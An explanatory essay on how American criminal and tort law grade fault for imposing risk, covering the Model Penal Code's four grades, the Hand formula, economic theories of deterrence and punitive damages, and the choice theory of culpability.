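# Recklessness and negligence: how the law grades blame for imposing risk

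## The legal grades of fault for risk

Recklessness and negligence are legal grades of fault for exposing others to a risk of harm. A reckless person sees the risk and takes it without good reason, while a negligent person fails to take reasonable care, often without noticing any danger. Two more serious grades cover people who act in order to cause harm and people who act while practically certain that harm will follow. Someone who caused a death may face life in prison or only a claim for money, depending on the grade.

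Both criminal law and tort law use these grades. In criminal law, the state prosecutes and seeks punishment. Tort law is the part of civil law under which an injured person sues whoever caused the injury, usually for money. CALI's *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law*, a chapter of a free casebook, explains that a driver who causes serious harm can be both guilty of a crime and liable in tort. The two cases run separately and under different rules. A prosecutor must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while a tort claimant usually need only show that the claim is more likely true than not. "Negligence" also has a narrower meaning in many American prosecutions than in tort cases.

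### The four grades in the Model Penal Code

The standard reference for criminal law is section 2.02 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985). The Institute, a private body of American judges, lawyers and academics, adopted the Code in 1962 as a template for state legislatures; the 1985 edition adds explanatory notes. The Code has no legal force of its own, but its influence has been large. According to the foreword to the 1985 edition, thirty-four new state codes drew on it in some part, though some followed it much more closely than others.

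Before the Code, judges worked with inherited terms such as "malice aforethought" and "general intent". Simons, in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, gives an example of the trouble these terms could cause. In a nanny's 1997 Massachusetts trial for murdering a baby, the judge told the jury to look for malice by considering whether a reasonable person, knowing what the nanny knew, would have known that her intentional act created a substantial risk of death. This test depended on what a reasonable person would have noticed, though the words "intentional" and "known" make it sound more demanding. Simons argues that, read literally, it would make a beginning driver guilty of murder if he changed lanes on a busy highway, forgot to check the blind spot and killed someone.

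The Code's drafters replaced the old terms with four, and confined strict liability (liability without any fault) almost entirely to minor offences that carry no more than a fine. Applied to a harmful result such as a death, the four grades run as follows, from the most serious down:

- A person acts *purposely* when causing the result is that person's "conscious object". The odds of success do not matter.
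- A person acts *knowingly* when aware that the result is "practically certain" to follow, whether or not it is welcome.
- A person acts *recklessly* who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of the result, where doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation.
- A person acts *negligently* who should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and is not, where the failure to perceive it is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take.

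Courts apply the grades to each element of an offence separately. If someone fires a rifle purposely but is only negligent about the risk of killing a hiker behind the target, that negligence determines the grade of homicide. If a statute names no grade, the Code requires at least recklessness. Proof of a higher grade always satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so showing that a killing was deliberate is no defence to a charge of reckless killing.

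Most disputes about risk concern recklessness, whose definition combines several tests. The first is that the defendant must have been aware of a risk and aware that it was substantial. *Dimensions of Negligence in Criminal and Tort Law* (Simons, 2002) describes a borderline case in which a person is aware of a very slight risk but should have inferred from the facts that it was large. Under the Code, that person is apparently only negligent. It is also unclear how conscious the awareness must be. Someone may know that children play behind a certain wall, and would remember it on a moment's thought, but not think of it while knocking the wall down. Simons lists such latent knowledge among the questions that a revision of the Code should settle.

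The risk must also be substantial, but the Code gives no figure. Lawyers disagree about whether this is a separate requirement or only part of judging whether the risk was justified. Suppose someone takes a one-in-a-million risk of killing a stranger for no reason. That person is not reckless if "substantial" is a separate threshold, but might be if "substantial" and "unjustifiable" express a single judgment, because the lack of any reason could then outweigh the small size of the risk. The disagreement matters most when the chance of harm is tiny and the possible harm is enormous.

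The risk must also be unjustifiable. A surgeon who operates knowing that one in ten patients dies during the procedure takes a large risk, but is not reckless if the operation is the patient's best hope. Under the definition, the jury must consider the "nature and purpose" of the conduct and the circumstances known to the defendant. Finally, the requirement of a gross deviation keeps ordinary misjudgment out of the criminal courts. A person who knowingly takes a risk that was, on balance, slightly too high has acted unjustifiably but not recklessly in the Code's sense.

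These tests overlap, and a later draft code reduces them to two. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* requires only awareness of a substantial risk and conduct that grossly deviates from the care of a reasonable person. It omits "unjustifiable" as a separate term. This changes little, because a jury can hardly decide how far someone strayed from reasonable conduct without considering the reasons for it.

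Negligence under the Code is recklessness without awareness of the risk. The unnoticed risk must still be substantial and unjustifiable, and the failure to notice it must still be a gross deviation. Simons finds no other difference between the two grades. Criminal negligence under the Code is therefore much worse than everyday carelessness, and closer to what tort lawyers call gross negligence. The drafters could have distinguished the grades differently. Older American criminal law often separated recklessness from negligence by the size of the risk, and Simons suggests that a code could instead use the defendant's indifference to the risk. English judges disagreed for two decades about whether recklessness requires awareness at all.

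The grades therefore require different kinds of finding. Purpose and knowledge are facts about the defendant's mind, and a jury can in principle establish them without making a value judgment. Negligence is almost wholly a judgment against a standard. Recklessness requires both, because the jury must determine what the defendant was aware of and then decide how badly a person with that awareness behaved.

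### How the grade changes the crime

In every criminal homicide the defendant caused a death, and the Model Penal Code distinguishes the offenses mainly by the grade of fault. Killing purposely or knowingly is murder, a first-degree felony with a maximum of life imprisonment (the American Law Institute took no position on whether states should keep the death penalty). Killing recklessly is manslaughter, a second-degree felony with an ordinary maximum of ten years. Killing negligently is negligent homicide, a third-degree felony with an ordinary maximum of five years. States have set other maximums.

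Under the Code, a reckless killing counts as murder if the defendant acted "under circumstances manifesting extreme indifference to the value of human life". A typical example is firing a gun into an occupied house for amusement, where the shooter need neither want a death nor think one certain. The Code also presumes this indifference when someone kills in the course of certain violent felonies, such as robbery or arson. Simons sees the drafters' return to an older category for the gravest crime as evidence of a real difficulty with the Code's four levels of fault. The District of Columbia draft fits extreme indifference into those levels by defining it as an "extreme" rather than a "gross" deviation from reasonable care. On that reading, murder and manslaughter can involve the same state of mind and differ in how far the defendant fell below the standard.

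Creating a risk can be a crime, called an endangerment offence, even if nobody is hurt. Section 211.2 of the Code makes it a misdemeanour, with an ordinary maximum of one year in prison, to engage recklessly in conduct that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious injury. Knowingly pointing a firearm at someone raises a presumption of both recklessness and danger, even if the person holding it believed it was unloaded.

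Many states have a similar offence. Pennsylvania's statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Recklessly endangering another person*, follows the Code almost word for word, while the Maine Legislature's *Reckless conduct* provision covers creating a substantial risk of serious bodily injury. The New Jersey Courts' jury instructions describe a larger-scale offence, recklessly creating a risk of "widespread injury or damage". This covers serious injury to at least five people, and damage to at least five homes or to a building that would normally hold 25 or more people.

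The Code's endangerment offence requires recklessness, so a grossly negligent person who happens to harm nobody does not commit it. At the highest level of fault, a person who tries to kill and fails commits attempted murder, a second-degree felony. Attempt requires a purpose to cause death or a belief that one's act will cause it. Recklessness is not enough, so a reckless person who kills nobody is guilty of endangerment, not attempted manslaughter.

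### The grades in tort

Judges have made most American tort law. The American Law Institute publishes Restatements that arrange this law as numbered rules, which courts often follow but are not required to. The current volume on physical injury, part of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, is *Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm* (2010). Its opening sections define intent, recklessness and negligence.

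Under section 1, which CALI prints in full, a person intends a consequence if they have the purpose of producing it or act "knowing that the consequence is substantially certain to result". Tort law thus combines the Code's two highest grades of fault into one.

Recklessness in section 2 has two conditions. The person must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to anyone in the same position. The burden of the neglected precaution must also be so slight, compared with the risk, that failing to take it shows indifference. This requires less awareness than the Code does, because someone who knew the facts but missed the obvious conclusion can still be reckless. The older Restatement (Second) similarly includes people with "reason to know" the relevant facts, in a definition that Justia's *CACI No. 3113. "Recklessness" Explained* quotes alongside a California jury instruction.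 The same page cites a 2016 California appeal about a care facility. The court held that a jury may see knowingly breaking staffing rules to cut costs, and so endangering elderly patients, as different in kind from simple negligence.

Courts have applied the concept of recklessness inconsistently. In *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, Rapp describes it as one of the oldest and least understood ideas in Anglo-American tort law, one that two centuries of effort have failed to define. Even Rapp's summary of the Restatement definition, "conscious disregard of a substantial risk of serious harm", leaves out people who merely had reason to know.

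Section 3 defines negligence as a failure to exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances. The main factors are the likelihood of harm, its potential severity, and the burden of reducing the risk, all judged by what a person could have foreseen beforehand. (The Hand formula compares the burden with the likelihood multiplied by the severity.) The definition doesn't depend on what the defendant noticed. Simons calls this "conduct negligence", in contrast to the Code's "cognitive negligence". A driver who sees a cyclist and squeezes past too closely is negligent in tort, and so is a driver who never looks. In a criminal court under the Code, the first driver might be reckless, and only the second would be called negligent. The meaning of a finding that a company "was negligent" therefore depends on the court, and in tort the company may have known about the danger all along.

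Many courts and statutes place gross negligence, roughly a marked departure from reasonable care, between negligence and recklessness. The Restatement gives it no section of its own, and its meaning varies by state, from very bad negligence to something that overlaps with recklessness. It matters mainly where a special rule protects defendants from claims of ordinary negligence. For instance, many states shield volunteers who give emergency help unless they were grossly negligent, and many courts refuse to apply a signed waiver to claims of gross negligence even if they would apply it to claims of ordinary negligence.

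Compensation usually does not depend on the grade of fault, since a broken leg costs the same to treat whether the defendant meant to break it or was looking at a phone. The grade does affect punitive damages, which go beyond compensation in order to punish. They are generally unavailable for ordinary negligence, can be available for recklessness, and are more readily available for intentional harm. Simons adds that where the defendant acted intentionally, a victim's own carelessness often reduces the award by less, and courts may hold the defendant responsible for more remote consequences.

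Intent also matters in workers' compensation and bankruptcy. An injured employee in Texas who has workers' compensation insurance can normally claim only the insurance benefits, but the Supreme Court of Texas allows a lawsuit if the employer caused the injury intentionally. The court concedes that the "substantially certain" half of the definition has been hard to apply in these cases. In bankruptcy, a debtor stays liable for wilful and malicious injury but can usually be released from a debt for injury that was only reckless. Bublick (2009) notes that proof of intent gives a claimant a basic case for physical harm, but that courts may attach further conditions when the intended harm is economic or emotional.

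Tort law normally requires harm for all these grades of fault, whereas the Code's endangerment offence does not. A negligent act is faulty from the moment it is done, judged by what was foreseeable then, but if it harms nobody, there is normally nobody to compensate and so no claim.

### Wrong acts, blameworthy people and results

Lawyers and philosophers use the word "culpability" for how much blame a person deserves for an act, which differs from whether the act was wrong. A pharmacist who unknowingly hands over poison from a bottle that the manufacturer mislabelled has done something wrong but deserves no blame. Someone who pulls the trigger on an enemy deserves a great deal of blame, even if the gun turns out to be empty and nobody was in danger.

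Definitions of recklessness combine a judgment about the act (a "substantial and unjustifiable risk") with a judgment about the person ("consciously disregards"). Robinson's *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard* objects that American statutes on risk-creation fail to separate which risks the law forbids from who is culpable for ignoring them, and that this makes the criminal law less effective. Simons contrasts a man who "negligently drives his car" with a woman who "knowingly drives her car". Knowledge is supposed to be the more serious grade of fault, yet only the man has done anything wrong, because "negligently" already means that the conduct was unjustified. "Knowingly" and "purposely", the terms for the higher grades, don't imply this, so a person who kills on purpose may still have a complete justification, such as self-defence.

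Outcome-based appraisal judges a risky act only by its results, ignoring the actor's state of mind. It can use either the actual results or the expected results, which are all the possible results, good and bad, each weighted by its probability at the time of acting. Expected harm is the bad part of the expected results, calculated by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding the products. A 1-in-100 chance of killing one person and a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a hundred both come to 0.01 expected deaths.

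### One risk taken by four people

Four builders each tip a load of rubble off a flat roof into an alley, on different evenings. Hardly anyone uses the alley at that hour, and each load has a 1 in 100 chance of killing a passer-by.

Ada tips the rubble in the hope of killing an enemy who sometimes walks home through the alley. Ben knows that people sometimes use the alley, but he tips the rubble to avoid carrying it downstairs. Cora also wants to avoid carrying it, and it doesn't occur to her that someone might be below, although she has walked through the alley herself. Dev knows the risk as well as Ben does, but the roof is giving way under the weight, thirty people are meeting in the room beneath, and there is no time to clear either the room or the alley.

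None of the four acts knowingly with respect to a death, because nobody can be practically certain of a result that has one chance in a hundred. Assume also that a jury would call a 1-in-100 chance of death substantial, which the Code leaves open. The legal results under the Code and ordinary tort principles are then these:

| | Crime if the passer-by dies | Crime if nobody is hurt | Tort claim if the passer-by dies |
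|---|---|---|---|
| Ada: on purpose | Murder, up to life | Attempted murder, up to 10 years | Yes, for an intentional tort |
| Ben: aware, no good reason | Manslaughter, up to 10 years; murder if extremely indifferent | Reckless endangerment, up to 1 year | Yes, for negligence and probably recklessness |
| Cora: unaware | Negligent homicide, up to 5 years, if her lapse was gross | None | Yes, for negligence |
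| Dev: aware, good reason | None | None | None in negligence |

If nobody is hurt, none of the four normally owes anything in tort. (Ada's enemy might have a claim for assault if he saw the rubble coming.)

Ada's low chance of killing the man does not help her, because purpose requires no minimum probability, and if he dies, he dies just as she planned. The tort definition of recklessness fits Ben's case most neatly. Looking over the edge, or stringing a rope across the alley, would have taken him a few minutes. Skipping such an easy precaution against a death is good evidence of indifference, which exposes him to punitive damages.

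Cora's criminal liability depends on how bad her lapse was. If a jury thinks it careless but not a gross deviation, she has committed no crime even if someone dies, though she still owes damages in tort, where ordinary carelessness is enough. H2O's *Appendix*, part of an online casebook, excerpts a Code provision that treats people as reckless if they miss a risk because of self-induced intoxication and would have seen it sober. If Cora missed the risk because she was drunk and her rubble killed someone, she would be guilty of manslaughter, like Ben.

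Dev has two answers to a prosecutor. He had a sufficient reason to run the risk, so it was not unjustifiable and he does not meet the definition of recklessness. He can also plead the Code's "choice of evils" defence, which covers conduct that the defendant believes necessary to avoid a greater harm. Neither answer stops the dead person's family from suing him, because a criminal justification does not affect civil remedies under an express rule in H2O's excerpts. But the family would have to show that he acted unreasonably, and on these facts they would probably fail. If Dev had negligently created the emergency by overloading the roof himself, he could not use the choice-of-evils defence against a charge of negligent homicide.

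These results depend heavily on luck. If a hundred people did what Ben did, on average one of them would kill somebody and face up to ten years in prison, or life if the jury found extreme indifference. The other ninety-nine would face a year at most, though they did the same thing in the same frame of mind. Cora would be guilty of a felony if someone died and of no crime if no one did. To that extent the law already judges risky acts by their actual results.

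Dev's act has much better expected results than the others, because the danger to thirty people outweighs 0.01 expected deaths in the alley. The acts of Ada, Ben and Cora have equal expected results, with 0.01 expected deaths each and almost no benefit. Their actual results are also equal whenever their luck is the same. Yet if the passer-by dies, the Code's maximum sentence is life for Ada, ordinarily ten years for Ben and five for Cora. Neither actual nor expected results explain those differences, so the law is plainly also doing something else.

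## Fault as a failure to weigh expected costs

Expected deaths alone could not distinguish Ada, Ben and Cora. Some economists of law reply that the comparison should also have included how easily each could have avoided the danger, how likely each was to escape punishment, and how strong a threat it would have taken to stop them. They argue that once a court counts these factors, the grades of fault follow expected harm fairly closely, and awareness and intention matter only as evidence of something else.

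The main writers are Richard Posner, a law professor who became a federal appeals judge, and the economists William Landes and Steven Shavell. *The Economic Structure of Tort Law* (Landes and Posner 1987) describes tort law as, on the whole, a system for spending the right amount on safety. Its model of negligence comes from a case about a barge.

### The sinking of the *Anna C*

On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and five other barges tied up outside her. A tug came to fetch a barge from the next pier, and two of its men did a poor job of readjusting the *Anna C*'s ropes before casting off a line that was in the way. All six barges broke loose and drifted downriver, where a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*'s hull. She tipped out the flour and sank. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was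 leaking. Her bargee, the man employed to look after her, had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier.

The barge's owner claimed for the damage, and the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947) turned partly on whether the owner was at fault too. Judge Learned Hand, writing for this federal appeals court, went through a century of decisions about absent bargees and found no general rule in them. He thought there could be none, because an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability P that the barge will break away, the loss L if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if

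B < P × L

This is the Hand formula, the best-known formula for negligence, which comes from a dispute about a claimant's care of its own property. Hand put no numbers into it. He observed that the danger grows when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded, and that on the other side "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that, in a busy wartime harbour, the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight unless there was an excuse, and this bargee had invented his excuse. The owner therefore recovered in full for the collision, which the bargee could not have prevented, but bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

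### One precaution at a time

The formula is easy to misapply because P × L is the expected loss without the precaution, and most precautions only reduce a risk. The right comparison is between the cost of a precaution and the expected loss it would remove.

Suppose a breakaway would cost $100,000, and that an unattended barge on ordinary ropes has a 10% chance of breaking away in a season. The owner can add three precautions, one after another:

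| Precaution added | Its cost | Chance of breakaway afterwards | Expected loss removed by this step | All precautions so far plus remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% | – | $10,000 |
| Daytime attendant | $2,000 | 4% | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Heavier ropes | $1,500 | 2% | $2,000 | $5,500 |
| Night watchman | $3,000 | 1% | $1,000 | $7,500 |

An owner who hires the attendant but keeps the old ropes is negligent, because new ropes costing $1,500 would have removed $2,000 of expected loss. An owner who also buys the ropes but doesn't hire the watchman is not negligent, because the watchman would cost $3,000 and remove only $1,000 of expected loss.

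Comparing total cost with total benefit gives the wrong answer here, because the watchman costs $2,000 more than he saves. The three precautions together cost $6,500 and remove $9,000 of expected loss, so on that comparison an owner without a watchman looks careless. Economists call the cost and benefit of one more step "marginal". The right level of care is the point at which the next step would cost more than it saves, which is also where the sum in the last column is lowest.

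The saving also depends on which precautions are already in place. With the old ropes, a watchman might be worth the money. *Reluctant Pluralist* (Simons 2015) discusses a fuller version by the legal philosopher Michael Moore, which weighs every level of every kind of precaution and how much of the activity to carry on, if any. Moore also counts the cost of gathering information and calculating, so an owner need not pay $5,000 for a survey to choose between two ropes that differ by $500.

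An accident can turn out in many ways, so *Origin of the Modern Standard of Due Care in Negligence* (1976) replaces the single product P × L with the expected harm summed over all possible injuries. The list of injuries has no obvious end, since one consequence leads to another. The article concludes that the formula has practical meaning only for judging past conduct and cannot serve as a general guide for someone deciding what to do.

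### What juries hear

Jurors decide most disputed questions of negligence, and they seldom hear of the formula. *On Determining Negligence* (Gilles 2001) reports that standard jury instructions typically tell jurors to apply the reasonable person standard without explaining it, while the Restatement and appeal courts typically explain negligence through costs and benefits. *What Judges Tell Juries about Negligence* (Kelley and Wendt 2002) collected the states' standard instructions. Drawing partly on that survey, *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"* (Wright 2003) found the test in none of them, apart from "one very limited exception".

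Appeal judges do not cite the case often either. By Wright's count, state courts cited *Carroll Towing* 49 times and federal appeals courts 57 times between 1947 and July 2002. Posner's court made 25 of the federal citations, all after he joined it. Hand mentioned the test in only eleven opinions, and Wright argues that Hand never used it to settle a question of negligence.

Keating (2015), in *Must the Hand Formula Not Be Named?*, agrees about the jury instructions but finds the three factors throughout the appellate cases, by name or in substance. They appear mostly where someone repeats a risky practice and has time to plan it, such as sending barges to sea without radios. Keating does not think this supports the economists. He quotes a 1949 opinion in which Hand called attempts to quantify the factors "illusory", and he attributes the economic reading to Posner.

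Posner claims that courts reach roughly the results the formula would give, whatever words they use, so the formula's absence from jury instructions does not refute him. Grady (2019), in *The American Negligence Rule*, treats cost-benefit analysis as the main constraint on what juries may find, which would also explain why jurors need not hear of it. But Wright disputes the results as well as the wording, and he cites studies in which the test almost never explained what courts decided. Few judges or jurors do the calculation, so the economic theory of negligence is best taken as an account of the pattern of their decisions, and a contested one.

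### Recklessness and intent as larger gaps

Posner (1985), in *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law*, extends the formula to crime. He notes that severe penalties also scare people away from lawful activities. The only way a driver can be certain of never causing a crash through negligence is not to drive. If prison followed whenever B was slightly less than P × L, people would drive too little, and courts would sometimes imprison people who had taken enough care.

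In Posner's view, criminal punishment for accidents therefore makes sense only when B is far below P × L, so that mistakes are unlikely, and L is large, since otherwise tort law can deal with the matter. Extremely careless driving that could easily kill someone meets both conditions, whatever the driver's state of mind. The first condition resembles the Restatement's requirement that a reckless person have neglected an easy precaution, but Posner drops the Restatement's other requirement, about what the person knew.

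Intentional harm is the extreme case. Someone who takes the wrong umbrella from a restaurant by mistake could have avoided it only by taking the trouble to check, and such mistakes are rare. A thief would have saved effort by leaving the umbrella alone, so the burden of avoiding the harm (B) is negative. The probability of harm (P) is high because people who want a result are more likely to bring it about. The two acts look the same, so a court has to examine the people's intentions to tell them apart.

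Posner warns against confusing intention with awareness. The managers of a railway are fairly sure that their trains will kill some people at crossings this year. He denies that this makes them murderers, because they gain nothing from the deaths, only from not paying for precautions, which may cost more than they are worth.

Deliberate wrongs also call for more than compensation. Suppose a jewel is worth $1,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a thief. If the thief had to pay only the owner's loss, he would still gain $9,000 by stealing it. Posner wants the penalty to exceed the thief's gain, say $11,000, so that people who want jewels have to buy them. For killing, he adds that the price people demand for facing a risk of death rises faster than the risk. Many will take a slightly more dangerous job for a little more pay, but hardly anyone would sell their life at any price. One certain death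 can therefore count for more than a thousand separate 1-in-1,000 risks, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

The theory gives a reason for punishing attempted murder less than murder. If the penalties were equal, someone who shot and missed would face no greater penalty for shooting again and killing the victim.

### When damages deter too little

If a wrongdoer has only one chance in ten of paying for a loss of $10,000, the threat of a $10,000 judgment amounts to an expected cost of $1,000. To restore the full threat, a court would have to multiply the damages by one divided by the probability of liability:

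D = L / p

Here L is the harm, p is the chance of being held liable, and D is the total award. With Posner's figures of $10,000 and 0.1, D is $100,000. Of that, $10,000 compensates the victim and the remaining $90,000 is punitive damages. The award times the chance of paying it is $10,000, so the wrongdoer's expected payment equals the harm.

On this account, the law is harsher on deliberate wrongs because people who plan a harm usually plan to get away with it, whereas accidents tend to happen in the open. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) conclude that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

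The part of an award that a defendant cannot pay has no deterrent effect. Someone with $20,000 who faces that $100,000 judgment can lose only the $20,000, and a one-in-ten chance of losing it is an expected cost of $2,000. Insurance doesn't help, because insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate harm. Shavell (1985) argues in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* that prison becomes necessary here because the payment needed to deter someone may exceed everything that person owns. Posner accepts the consequence that criminal law exists mainly for people without much money, while tort law deters the affluent.

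Another remedy is to charge for the risk before any harm happens. A driver whose speeding creates a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 million loss could pay a fine of $100, which almost anyone can afford. Posner explains speeding fines in roughly this way.

Actual awards fit the theory only in part. Landes and Posner (1986), in *New Light on Punitive Damages*, looked at recent volumes of American appeal decisions and found that courts had upheld punitive damages in 23% of the intentional tort cases and 2% of the accident cases. One would expect this difference if deliberate wrongdoers hide more often, but also if courts simply punish bad intentions. The thirteen accident cases are more informative. In eleven of them, Landes and Posner found plain evidence of recklessness or gross negligence, which is the legal test, but they did not report whether those defendants had been likely to escape.

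The two explanations give different results when a reckless person acts openly. If Ben tips his rubble in front of witnesses and has the money to pay, his chance of being held liable is close to 1. The multiplier is then also close to 1, so he should owe almost no punitive damages. By the same reasoning, if a company leaks a chemical through a small, honest oversight, and investigators can trace only one such leak in ten, the company should pay ten times the harm. Courts generally do the opposite, because they can award punitive damages for recklessness but not for ordinary negligence.

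Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that their approach is in tension with the law's emphasis on how reprehensible the defendant was. They also mention that punitive damages can take away the illicit satisfaction of a malicious act, but this applies to Ada and not Ben. The US Supreme Court has made reprehensibility central and presumes that punitive damages should be less than ten times the compensation. Deterrence requires a ratio of nine to one, just inside that limit, when the chance of liability is one in ten, but ninety-nine to one when it is one in a hundred. Calandrillo (2010) concludes that the Court needs a lesson in economics, but one could equally conclude that the Court is pursuing a goal other than deterrence.

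### Blame as an instrument

Some consequentialists, who judge acts by their effects, say the same about blame as these economists say about damages. They treat blaming someone as an act that is justified if it does enough good, for example by discouraging the person from doing the same again or by making others more careful. On this view, saying that someone deserves blame means that blaming people like them is useful, and the blame doesn't have to match a separate fact about desert.

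Posner applies this reasoning to the stigma of a criminal conviction. Disgrace is part of the force of punishment, but it is wasted on people whom no threat could have stopped. He would therefore confine dangerous insane people without branding them as criminals. A bad upbringing, however, is no defence for someone whom the threat of punishment could have deterred. Writers have also applied economic reasoning to anger. *Origin of the Modern Standard of Due Care in Negligence* quotes Posner's earlier suggestion that indignation at negligence may be rooted in the waste of resources. Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, argues that when courts express anger they signal commitment and coordinate what people expect of one another. For example, if everyone on a building site expects outrage over a skipped safety check, few will skip it, which reinforces the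 expectation.

On this view, awareness matters as evidence and because it makes a person easier to deter. Ben already knew that people used the alley, so avoiding the harm took less effort for him than for someone who would have had to investigate. His willingness to go ahead anyway also suggests that he may do it again. And because he was thinking about the danger when he acted, he could have weighed a prison sentence against the walk downstairs. Cora was not thinking about the danger, so the threat of a penalty could not have influenced her that evening. It could only have led her to form better habits beforehand.

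### Equal danger, unequal blame

The size of the gap between B and P × L does not explain the difference in sentences. If a life is valued at $10 million, purely for illustration, a 1-in-100 chance of a death has an expected cost of $100,000. Ben could have avoided it with perhaps $50 worth of effort. Cora would have needed the same effort plus a few dollars' worth of attention. Ada spent $50 worth of effort choosing her moment, so her B is minus $50. All three gaps are within about 0.1 per cent of $100,000, yet if the passer-by dies the maximum sentences are five years, ten years and life.

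Deterrence and future danger have to explain the rest, and they explain Ada's case well. She wants the man dead, so deterring her takes a stronger threat, and she will probably try again if she misses.

The economic theory has more trouble distinguishing Ben from Cora. Posner groups extreme carelessness with gross negligence and treats both as manslaughter, which ignores the Model Penal Code's line between people who notice a risk and people who don't. To see whether that line could matter in itself, suppose that Ben and Cora are equally likely to do the same thing again, equally easy to catch and equally able to pay. Suppose also that a given penalty would prevent as many acts like hers as like his, because people like Cora would respond by training themselves to look. The economic theory then gives no basis for distinguishing them. Many people would still blame Ben more, because he considered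 the danger to a stranger and decided that it mattered less than the trouble of walking downstairs.

A defender of the theory can answer that no court ever meets such a pair, that awareness goes with danger often enough to make a good general rule, and that courts cannot measure how easily each defendant can be deterred. This is a reasonable defence of the statute, but it doesn't justify blaming Ben more once we know that he is no more dangerous than Cora and no easier to deter. The defender could add that our extra anger at people like Ben is a useful habit, formed on ordinary cases and not worth unlearning for unusual ones. That is consistent, but people are angry about what Ben did, and this justification has little to do with that.

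The theory could also rank negligence as worse than recklessness. Posner points out that people who are hard to deter may need longer sentences. If twenty years would stop nearly all hired killers but only thirty would stop people who kill on impulse, the extra ten years for the impulsive may be worth their cost. By the same reasoning, if it took a harsher threat to make inattentive people attentive, Cora might have to serve longer than Ben. Whether recklessness is worse than negligence would then depend on research into how each kind of person responds to penalties, but someone who thinks Ben deserves more blame doesn't base that judgment on such research.

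## The view that only conscious risk-taking is blameworthy

Ben knew that someone might be in the alley, but Cora did not think of it. Choice theorists hold that this difference determines which of them deserves blame, regardless of how either would respond to a penalty. In their view, people deserve blame only for what they choose, given what they believe at the time. They would blame Ben because he chose to put strangers at risk, but not Cora, who chose only to tip out some rubble.

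Two American law professors, Alexander and Ferzan, give the most thorough version of this view in *Crime and Culpability* (2009), with contributions from a third, Stephen Morse. They are retributivists, who think the state may punish wrongdoers because they deserve it, but never more than they deserve. Their second book, *Reflections on Crime and Culpability* (2018), keeps the theory and applies it to harder cases. In *A Reply to Our Critics* (2022), they explain that they meant that book's title literally and were not rethinking their views.

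### Believed risks and reasons

In this theory, culpability depends on the risks the actor believes the act creates for others and on the actor's reasons for taking them. Lawford-Smith, in a review of *Crime and Culpability*, explains the method with the book's image of a scale. The actor's beliefs determine what goes on each side, and the court decides which side is heavier. Suppose a woman bombs a factory, believing that it is almost certainly empty and makes weapons for an unjust war. In fact, it makes car parts, and people are working overtime inside. The court must judge her by these mistaken beliefs, but it decides for itself, whatever her own opinion, whether destroying a weapons factory would justify the small risk she thought she was taking.

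In symbols, an act is roughly culpable if

q₁H₁ + q₂H₂ + … > r₁G₁ + r₂G₂ + …

Each H is a harm the act might do to someone else, and q is the probability the actor assigns to it. Each G is a good the actor is pursuing, or at least knows the act may achieve, and r is the probability the actor assigns to it. Criminal punishment requires the left side to be much larger than the right, so that people who misjudge a close call stay out of prison.

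Simons, in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, a friendly but mostly critical review of the book, compares this test to the Hand formula. The main difference is that under this test the court uses the actor's own estimate of the probability, even a foolish one. Alexander and Ferzan defend this with the example of a man who drops a bowling ball off a building to measure gravity, believing that there are people below. His companion thinks the danger is greater than he does, the doorman thinks it is slightly smaller, and a window washer with a better view can see that hardly anyone is there. An all-knowing observer would put the probability at either zero or one. Alexander and Ferzan see no principled way to choose one of these estimates as the "real" risk, so they use the man's own.

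Lawford-Smith replies that Alexander and Ferzan have overlooked two familiar kinds of probability. One is physical, such as the chance that a radium atom will decay in a given period, and the other measures how strongly the available evidence supports a claim. Either could replace the actor's estimate without requiring an all-knowing observer. This answers the bowling ball argument, but it doesn't show that someone who misjudged the evidence deserves blame. Alexander and Ferzan have a separate argument about that.

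### One grade of fault and no minimum risk

On this view, the Model Penal Code's upper grades, purpose and knowledge, become special cases of recklessness. Someone who acts knowingly believes harm is almost certain. Someone who acts purposely takes the risk for an especially bad reason, since wanting someone dead can hardly justify endangering them.

Alexander and Ferzan also rank the reasons for taking a risk, because the inequality alone does not distinguish Ada from Ben. Both believed there was a 1-in-100 chance of a death, and neither had a weighty reason for taking that risk. Evil and antisocial reasons increase culpability, trivial ones leave it unchanged, decent ones reduce it, and weighty ones can justify the act. Ada is more culpable than Ben because her reason was evil and his was trivial. Dev had a weighty reason and did nothing wrong.

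*The Essence of Culpability*, the book's second chapter, argues that recklessness has no separate threshold for the size of the risk, because "substantial" in the Code's definition is not independent of "unjustifiable". A one-in-a-million risk of killing a stranger, taken for no reason, is therefore culpable, though only slightly. By the same reasoning, even careful driving can be reckless. In one example, Frankie drives carefully to the house of someone she intends to murder. Her driving still poses a small risk to other road users, and nothing worthwhile comes of the trip, so Alexander and Ferzan conclude that the drive itself is reckless. They find it a close question whether Deborah, who drives carefully but hardly enjoys it, is reckless too.

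Simons agrees that the Code should drop its threshold, or at least make an exception for especially bad reasons. But he thinks other road users would accept the risk from Deborah's careful driving, and that this hypothetical consent justifies it. A very small benefit may also justify the risk of driving. If Frankie drops a friend at the shops on her way, her driving is probably justifiable, whatever she intends to do when she arrives.

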